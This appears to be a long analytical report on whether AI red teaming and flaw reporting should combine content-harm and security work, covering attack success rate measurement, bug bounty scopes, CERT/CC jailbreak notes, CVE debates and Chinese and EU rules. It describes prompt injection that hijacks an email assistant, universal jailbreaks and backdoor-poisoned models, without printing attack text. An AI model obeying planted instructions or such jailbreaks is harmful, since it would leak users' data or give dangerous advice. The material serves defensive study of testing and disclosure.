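Sinha and colleagues also argue that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. Parts that are secure on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. This is their response to the view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

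Testing only the assistant's model, for example, might show that it obeys planted instructions, while testing only the mail software might reveal nothing wrong. A team has to test the two together to learn whether the hold on outgoing messages protects the user.

This is a convincing case for combining two kinds of security testing, but a weaker one for including content harms. Sinha and colleagues call the imitation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming, and many content harms have no adversary. They allow for psychological and social harms if the goals of the exercise include them, so the operator would have to ask for those harms to be included.

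Majumdar and colleagues instead object that red teaming has become too narrow. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking, which cybersecurity made strictly adversarial and AI developers then reduced to a search for flaws in models. They argue that many failures come from decisions made before anyone writes code, or from how a model, its users and their surroundings interact, and that technical staff who test a finished model will miss these. They therefore propose that mixed teams, including policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system is used, question the system at seven stages from inception to retirement, in addition to testing the model.

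At the inception stage, for example, someone might ask why an assistant that gives medical advice needs to send email. Testers attacking the finished product are unlikely to ask that.

This broader red teaming can cover the wrong dose, but it is harder to use as evidence. A team that spends two weeks trying to reach a mailbox can report whether it got there, whereas a team that questions everyone's assumptions may greatly improve the product without establishing any claim in an assurance case. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. Sinha and colleagues' proposal relies even more on those practices transferring.

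### Who can judge an answer

One objection to a single red team is that security testers can't tell whether an answer is medically wrong, biased or psychologically harmful. A tester who doesn't know a medicine's maximum dose could miss a dangerous answer. Majumdar and colleagues cite research that found most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

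Automated graders don't solve this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found language models could identify hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team needed human experts.

Sinha and colleagues reply that red teams can consult specialists, such as psychologists on psychological harm and virologists on weapons. This helps a team judge a model's answers, but someone also has to think of the questions. For example, a pharmacist would know that parents confuse two strengths of the same syrup. A security tester who consults the pharmacist only after collecting the answers may never have asked about it.

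Testers' instructions can also exclude a subject from the start. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then used one language model to run 22,500 simulated attacks and test how much the instructions mattered. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad category of harm or a very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly.

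The last result complicates assurance, because test results are hard to interpret without a definition of harm. If the operator adds a definition between two rounds of testing, the success rate may fall even though the assistant hasn't changed. The attackers in these simulations were AI models, so human testers may react differently. But Feffer and colleagues' broader point, that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, surely applies to people too.

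### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They begin with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know how future patients will do, which these figures only estimate. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three years in the other, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part.

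An attack success rate is also an estimate, here of the probability that a certain kind of attack will achieve its goal. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful.

- Conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Testers therefore have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from and what the attacker can do.
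- Measurement validity: the test must measure those probabilities accurately. The prompts have to represent the stated goals, and the judge, which may be a person or a program, has to apply the stated definition of success.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study that tested two attack methods against the same model and reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. For each harmful request, the researchers collected 392 responses with their own method, picked the most promising one and counted a success if it was harmful. With the older method, they judged only one response. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 attempts works, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single attempt works.

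Repetition alone can produce a gap this large. A method with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, for every request, would score about 1% with a single attempt and 98% with the best of 392. The newer method may still be better, but these two figures don't show that it is. A fairer test would give both methods 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition works without any special attack method. In an earlier study, one model had complied with 31% of a set of harmful requests when asked once in plain words. They gave that model each request 50 times, with its settings changed to make the answers more varied, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable,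 but they suggest that much of the success of some elaborate attacks comes from the number of attempts.

The same set of 160 supposedly harmful requests illustrates a problem of validity. One request asked for an explanation of the paid subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine may be safe.

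Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even if the prompts are good. On average, the measured success rate is

measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But its errors differ. On the first system t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, which gives a measured rate of 0.46. On the second, t is 0.9 and f is 0.3, which gives 0.60. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge reads its answers. Testers should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each system.

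In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses from two older models to eight automated judges. One judge put the attack success rate at 4.4% for the first model and 1.9% for the second, and another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%, so they disagreed about which model was easier to attack. A human grader found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). The second judge had counted many refusals as harmful, mostly because the requests were about bombs or other weapons.

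Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. Some of the disagreement arose because judges weigh these two questions differently, often without the researchers saying so. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 did not define it at all.

When a red team asks a model how to forge a prescription, it can test whether the guardrail breaks and whether the answer would help a forger. A useless explanation breaks the guardrail without helping a forger. If a security team and a content harm team share one success rate without agreeing whether to count such answers, nobody will know what the rate measures.

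Comparing success rates for different attacks on the same model requires similar care. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat and 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent reads. The two sets of attacks were different, so these rates don't show that the model is 75 times as vulnerable to hidden instructions. The second rate is still more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' email.

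### What one red team could share

Bullwinkel and colleagues' report is a useful test of the premise because it describes Microsoft's red team, which looks for both kinds of failure. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It records every finding in one template, which covers the system, the person the testers are imitating (an attacker or an ordinary user), the method, the weakness and the impact.

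Three of the report's case studies show the range of problems this shared testing covered. In one, testers played users in distress, including people who said they intended to harm themselves. In another, they tested an image generator for bias by asking for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender. In the third, they found that an outdated component in a video-processing service let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a malicious file.

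| Part of the work | What served both | What had to be separate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One red team | Experts in psychology, sociology and medicine for harm to distressed users |
| Tools | PyRIT, Microsoft's software for generating prompts, running attacks and scoring responses | Scanning of the services behind the video application |
| Test inputs | Prompt injection, both to obtain illegal content and to steal data | Ordinary requests for the bias test, and a malicious file for the server flaw |
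| Judgement | A common template for findings | Detailed policies on what counts as harmful content |

The shared template fits some cases badly. Its categories come partly from catalogues of attacks, and the entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although people who tell a chatbot about their grief aren't evading anything. The label is harmless if everyone understands the form, but a developer who counted such entries to estimate how many attackers to expect would include people who aren't attackers.

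The tests also had to establish different things. The team needed only one working attack to demonstrate the server flaw, and the developers then updated and isolated the component. One picture of a male boss is not evidence of bias, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a security flaw is usually reproducible and its severity easy to assess. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so, why it did, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful.

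*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a single framework for testing agents, but the framework contains the same division. It checks most parts of an agent for particular flaws, but tests for jailbreaks by running a large set of attacks and measuring how often they work.

Red-teaming logs could probably serve both content-harm and security assessments if they recorded every attempt in detail, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say little about them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a misleading success rate afterwards because they kept only summaries. A security engineer also needs a full record to trace an attack.

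Sharing tools has become easier since the report. Microsoft offers customers an automated red-teaming agent, built on PyRIT, for both safety and security risks (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into repeatable tests. These tests are good for checking that an old failure hasn't returned, but an attacker who adapts will try attacks they don't cover.

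CAISI, the government AI centre at NIST, divided its tests in a similar way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download, which CAISI ran on its own servers. To test resistance to hijacking, CAISI placed attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. To test refusal of harmful requests, it used separate prompts and attacks, and graded both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave.

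The results differed enough that an average would have been misleading. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked, although CAISI's automated attacker did better with attacks tailored to the model. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. Grading the detail of the model's answers was also worthwhile, because jailbreaks often made them less detailed.

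CAISI's safeguard tests concern people who want something harmful, so they provide no evidence about whether a model gives a parent the correct dose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report covers tests of health answers and tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate chapters. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise leave standard safety benchmarks to partner teams, although they think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does.

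*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. The assistant's operator could do this by giving pharmacists a random sample of real dosing questions, along with any dangerous ones the red team found. It would have to report the two sets separately. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from both real use and human red teaming, which is a sensible way to compare it with an earlier model. But testers choose such requests because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate would greatly overstate how often an ordinary parent gets a wrong dose.

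## Reporting and repairing harmful outputs and vulnerabilities

One premise of the argument for two processes is that content harms and adversarial security failures need different repairs. If so, red teams and users may also need different channels for reporting them, because the details that help an engineer fix a leak may not help anyone improve dosing advice. Jailbreaks are a good test of this because Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, have each treated them differently.

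### Five steps and what they assume

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the responsible company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call this a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies that usually keeps the flaw secret for a few months.

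Suppose a researcher finds that any user of the health and email assistant can open other people's attachments by changing a number in a web link. OpenAI (2025) has published a policy for its own products that follows the usual steps for such cases.

1. Report. The researcher describes the flaw to the company, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge such reports within three business days. This assumes that there is a discrete flaw to describe and that the researcher knows whose it is.
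2. Reproduce. Staff follow the description to see whether they get the same result. They need access to the affected version, and it has to behave the same way each time.
3. Rate. Staff judge how much damage an attacker could do, which affects how urgently they act and how much they pay. This assumes that they can tell who would be harmed.
4. Fix. Engineers write a patch while both sides keep the flaw confidential. Here they would add a check that the attachment belongs to the person asking for it.
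5. Publish. The company and the researcher agree on a date and describe the flaw, often under a CVE identifier. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that gives each flaw its own number. Publication is most useful if readers can find out whether they have the affected version and install the patch.

The wrong painkiller dose fits hardly any of these steps, unlike the attachment flaw, which fits them all. A parent can report one bad answer, but the underlying flaw may be that the model confuses two units in one answer out of 1,000, across many phrasings. The operator may also have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the report.

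AI failures are hard to reproduce even when they are well documented. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, say that a clear report with a video sometimes isn't enough for Google's staff to reproduce the failure. Closely related models respond differently, and the same model can answer the same request differently. Staff who can't reproduce a failure don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in 100 attempts. At that rate, they would still have a 37% chance of missing it in 100 attempts.

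### Patches and retraining

The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two government tests of OpenAI's systems that led to quite different repairs. In one, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

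Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in repeated rounds. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers, which are models that detect forbidden content.

Repairs do differ, but both of these tests involved attackers. The more important difference is whether engineers can change one component or have to change the model's behaviour in general. A wrong dose might come from a wrong figure in the assistant's reference work, which an editor could correct in a minute. The hold on outgoing mail also changes only one component, while retraining the model against planted instructions has no obvious end.

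Reporters usually can't tell which kind of repair a failure needs. A parent who is given a wrong dose, for example, can't see the reference work it came from. A company therefore has to investigate reports before it can sort them by repair, which is an argument for receiving them in one place even if different people fix the failures.

### Google's single panel

Google extended its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to generative AI in October 2023. Google received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox say this rate is similar to that of Google's wider programme, so AI reports within the chosen scope were about as useful as others.

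That scope excluded jailbreaks for three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible.

Duplicate submissions are a reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, but hardly a reason not to read them. The objection that there are infinitely many jailbreaks is stronger because it concerns repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer might block one class after another and never finish.

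In October 2025 Google started a separate AI reward programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that the programme put abuse and security issues in a single reward table. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available under either heading. Abuse risks, as Google uses the term, often come from a product's features rather than a coding error, so the panel reviews together two kinds of problem that other companies separate.

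Google continued to exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products.

Google's exclusion of prompt injection doesn't cover every such attack. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope, and that Google sent content violations to other channels. A planted instruction seems to qualify if it affects a victim's account or data, as one that steals mail would.

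Google suspended another bounty for its open-source software in autumn 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, most of them invalid. Garland (2026) reported in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google's other reward programmes remained active.

### OpenAI's two public bounties and a private one

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. According to a reposted Verge report, the program excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses because model safety issues didn't fit well in a bug bounty.

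In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Two teams sort the submissions and may move them between the safety and security programmes, depending on scope and on who owns the problem. General jailbreaks are still out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It therefore now accepts some safety problems, provided they can be repaired in roughly the same way as a security flaw.

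OpenAI's safety programme covers planted instructions that hijack a user's agent, so the stolen mail case belongs there. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. A threshold spares staff from chasing failures they can't reproduce, but 50% is high for an attack that someone can repeat. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though a thief could keep sending emails until one worked.

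Staff would also need many trials to apply the threshold fairly. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has about a one in six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials. The attack that OpenAI fixed within a day for CAISI was close to the threshold.

The choice of programme also affects the reward. When OpenAI's safety bounty opened, Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that exceptional security findings could still earn a base reward of $100,000, and now up to $172,000 with bonuses. A researcher who can present a mail theft as an access control failure therefore has a good financial reason to do so.

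Jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon go through a third, private route. OpenAI ran a campaign on these in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI (2026) announced an ongoing programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. The method must defeat a challenge OpenAI set in advance, on a named model. This gives the jailbreak some of what it otherwise lacks as a bug report, including a specific version and an agreed test of success. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

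### CERT/CC's vulnerability notes

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It is especially useful when one flaw affects several companies, because it can notify them all and arrange a common publication date. In 2025 it published jailbreaks in the same format as software flaws.

CERT/CC's January note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes a jailbreak of one product. CERT/CC notified OpenAI in December, reproduced the jailbreak several times and recorded that OpenAI had mitigated it. So a jailbreak can evidently go through most of the five steps.

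In April, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) named eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and nearly the same wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thinks their reach across so many services increases the danger. ChatGPT appeared again three months after OpenAI had dealt with a different jailbreak, which fits Google's worry that repairing one jailbreak leaves others.

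DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that the internal details its model appeared to reveal were invented. The note lists DeepSeek among the affected services, but its table of companies' responses lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks. With an ordinary software flaw, both sides could settle this by checking which versions contain the faulty code, but the note names no model versions and no patch. It says that various companies altered their services, but not which ones or how, so readers can't tell whether a particular service is still vulnerable to either method.

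Even so, CERT/CC told eight companies' users that the weakness was common to the industry, which they would not have learned from any single company's bounty.

### Where the three failures would go

Suppose that Google or OpenAI ran the health and email assistant and somebody reported each of its three failures.

| Failure | Google's AI programme | OpenAI's public bounties | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
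| Wrong dose | Out of scope, though the parent can flag the answer in the product | Safety bounty, case by case, if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete repair | Probably out of scope, since nobody exploited a weakness |
| Stolen mail | In scope as theft of sensitive data | Safety bounty if it works at least half the time, or security bounty if it also exceeds the user's permissions | In scope, with warnings to other companies that may have the same weakness |
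| Forged prescription | Out of scope, though the user can flag the answer in the product | Out of scope unless the report shows real potential for harm | In scope, judging by the 2025 notes |

The stolen mail is the easiest to report, since all three have a place for it. Information about the wrong dose can be lost in two ways. A parent who presses a thumbs-down button sends one answer without an explanation. A pharmacist who asks 500 questions and notices that the assistant confuses two strengths of the same syrup has found something much more valuable, but the button offers no way to report a pattern.

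A report about the forged prescription can go to the wrong company. If an operator rents its model from a developer, the rule against forgery advice may be the operator's own, and the developer may reasonably say that nothing is wrong with its model. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version and the product it was used through, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

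A report about a planted instruction that changes a dose would probably be the most likely to reach the wrong team. The parent would see only bad advice and report it as that, so the report would join thousands of complaints about wrong answers and the security team might never see it. OpenAI's rerouting helps once a report has reached one of its bounty programmes, but a worried parent is unlikely to apply to one.

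Most AI companies offer less than these three. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among policies that took a position, ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Only one accepted hallucinations (invented or false answers), and six excluded them.

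Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents, most of which concerned unsafe content. Journalists, users and researchers submit the cases, so the database probably overrepresents failures that are easy to see, and an undetected theft of email might never appear in it. But the mismatch between the policies and the incidents is large enough to suggest that companies have built their reporting channels around the failures that security teams know how to handle.

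### Should model behaviour get a CVE identifier?

OpenAI does not give CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or bypasses of its policies. It generally doesn't give them to flaws on its own servers either, so even the flaw behind the stolen mail might not get one. This makes some sense, because an identifier mainly helps people who have to update their own software, and the users of a hosted assistant have nothing to install.

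CVE identifiers are for discrete, fixable weaknesses that break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that follows a hostile prompt is working as trained, and that the fault lies in the application that failed to restrict the prompt or the model's access. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious command passed on by a website. An identifier issued only because a model can be jailbroken would also apply to nearly every other model.

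The argument works well for the stolen mail because an engineer can identify and repair the flaw, which is the application's permission to send without approval. It works less well for the forged prescription, where the failure is the model's answer and no surrounding application has leaked anything.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. That flaw is in a particular file, and anyone who has downloaded the file can check whether they have it and delete it.

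An identifier would not show how serious a jailbreak is. Speakers at a forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that CVE is a naming system, and that a record doesn't show what an organisation should fix first. Anthropic has drafted a separate severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

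Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating of an ordinary flaw can change too, but here the model's behaviour is identical and only the other tools have changed. By the same reasoning, the film-script trick would score very low if the assistant only repeated what a textbook says about forged prescriptions.

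### One report for every kind of flaw

Several researchers want a reporting system that doesn't require people to first classify a problem as a safety or security issue. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) noted that many important reports of bias don't meet the definition of a vulnerability, and proposed the broader term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design.

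Shayne Longpre and colleagues took this further in a 2025 proposal with three parts, summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025): a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal protection for testers who follow them, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports between companies and track how the companies responded. The centre matters because flaws often transfer from one model to another, as CERT/CC's April note showed.

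FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working version of part of this plan. Longpre and colleagues first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and accepts every kind of flaw and incident. Reporters first answer a few questions that classify the problem, then see only the fields that apply. They can send one report to several recipients.

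With the planted instruction that changes a dose, the parent could describe the bad advice and mention the web page the assistant had consulted. Staff who knew about prompt injection might then connect the two. People could also report the wrong dose and the forged prescription.

The shared form blurs the distinction between a hazard and a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and say only that safety engineers commonly use the first word and security professionals the second. Treating them alike is convenient for a parent filling in a form, but it would be a mistake in an assurance case, because the operator has to know whether the condition does harm by itself or only when somebody exploits it. Answers to the classifying questions can provide some of this information, but the people who receive the report will have to work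 out the rest.

The system is also at an early stage. When it was released, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. One of the system's connections is to CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report and contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC's two notes on jailbreaks show no CVE identifier, so it isn't clear how often it would assign one to model behaviour. The system doesn't oblige companies to act on the reports they receive.

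### Single reports and trends

The main objection to excluding content issues is that outside researchers then have no accountable way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this objection from their experience as professional jailbreak researchers, which also gives them an interest in better reporting channels. When they tried Google's in-product tools, they found no acknowledgement, no way to track a report, and nowhere to describe a method rather than a single response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

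The private programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic answer reports, but their non-disclosure agreements bar participants from publishing findings without consent, even after the problem is fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company that the same method works on its model. A researcher who won't sign an agreement can stay silent or post the jailbreak on social media.

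A good argument for Google's approach to most content harms is that a trend across many reports is more informative than any single report. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to 100 parents a day, and one in 50 reports it. The operator receives about 14 reports a week, none of which reveals much on its own. If a new model doubles the error rate, the weekly total will rise to about 28. Chance would rarely produce such a rise, so staff should investigate what changed. Paying for each bad answer reported would add cost and attract people who hunt for bad answers, which would distort the count.

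But trends only show the problems that users notice. Parents will report an insult at once but may never realise that a plausible dose was wrong. Trends also don't help with a universal jailbreak, because a single report may describe a method that works on thousands of requests, and the developer needs to read it before someone else finds the method.

The objection and the reply are mostly about different kinds of report. An operator can simply count complaints about individual answers, but give a case number, a named contact and a deadline to anyone who describes a repeatable method or a systematic error. Both the pharmacist with 500 questions and the researcher with a universal jailbreak would qualify. The operator doesn't need to offer a bounty to do this. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can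 submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies.

Such a channel would still take a lot of work to run. Participants in the CVE forum described duplicates, false positives and invented findings from AI tools, and workloads that were hard to sustain. Jailbreaks would probably be worse, because a language model can produce endless variants and staff couldn't identify duplicates by tracing them to the same faulty line of code. An operator could ask people who report jailbreaks for the exact model and product, the number of attempts and the number of successes, and could set aside reports that lack these details. It should not require the same details from someone reporting harm, such as a parent whose child has just received the wrong dose.

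## AI rules and developer frameworks that merge or separate the two

Rules set by regulators and by the model's developer may limit how far the operator of the health and email assistant can combine its safety and security work. Some of these rules cover harmful output and attacks in one document, and others cover them separately. The argument for two processes depends on the assumption that one concern crowds out the other in a merged process, and the rules provide some evidence on whether this happens.

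### A Chinese cybersecurity standard that mostly tests content

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), treats harmful content as a cybersecurity matter. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The national technical committee on cybersecurity proposed it, and the drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is only a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

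The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
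| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Content unfit for sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that doesn't help the user | 20 |

None of the 31 is an attack or a weakness in software.

To test a service, the provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and updates them at least once a month. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software grades the answers to at least 1,000. In both samples, 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. Testers also try at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. They try at least 300 more that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. This last limit is sensible because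 a provider could otherwise pass with a model that refuses anything sensitive.

The 90% threshold gives little protection against a rare but serious harm. A wrong painkiller dose would probably count as grossly inaccurate content in a medical service, a risk for which the provider needs only 20 test questions. If the assistant got all 20 wrong and answered everything else well, it would still score 99% on the full set of 2,000. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can also choose the subjects of the other 870.

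To address attacks, the standard requires providers to audit the code they use, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor input for injection attacks and keep training systems separate from those that serve users. But assessors check most of this by reading documents. For injection attacks, they look for a detection plan and monitoring logs. They don't have to try any attacks, and the standard sets no attack success rate at which a system fails. An assistant that obeyed every planted instruction could therefore pass this item if its provider had the right records.

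The document, which has "cybersecurity" in its title, therefore sets numerical pass marks for content but mostly requires paperwork for security. A company with a month left before an assessment would probably spend most of it on the content test questions. Content work seems to be crowding out security work, although the imbalance may partly reflect how China divides the subject between documents, since separate standards cover the security of training data and data annotation. A security pass mark based on a fixed list of attacks would also have been poor evidence that a system could resist a determined attacker.

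Each requirement in the standard is assessed separately, and the results aren't combined into one score. The standard requires a named person to be responsible for intellectual property in training data, but it doesn't specify who must accept the remaining risk from harmful content or attacks. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, is unsure whether China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

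### One word for safety and security

The standard's English title depends on who translates it, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The drafters' English title begins "Basic security requirements". CSET mostly chose "safety" because it considers the text mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

Russian also has one word for both safety and security, *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues explain that this mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries. Safety techniques were often easier to share, because information about security could reveal vulnerabilities in America's own systems. For example, a design that stops a weapon from detonating in a fire would count as safety, and the guards' procedures at a storage site as security. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they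 meant, especially in translation.

Qi and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that includes security, and other countries might be surprised that the term covers more than it does in other fields. But they don't give an example of a nuclear negotiation that failed over the word. Their account supports the fairly modest lesson of defining the terms early.

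Having one word for both safety and security doesn't force anyone to adopt one process. The Chinese drafters had one word but wrote very different requirements for content and attacks. One of the EU's AI documents covers both subjects in a single chapter, though the EU's English texts have two words.

### The EU's two articles and one chapter

The EU's AI Act separates content harms from adversarial security failures for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in some medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

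Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both accidental failures and attacks but sets different requirements for them. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises robustness as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and cybersecurity as protection against attacks such as poisoned training data. Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

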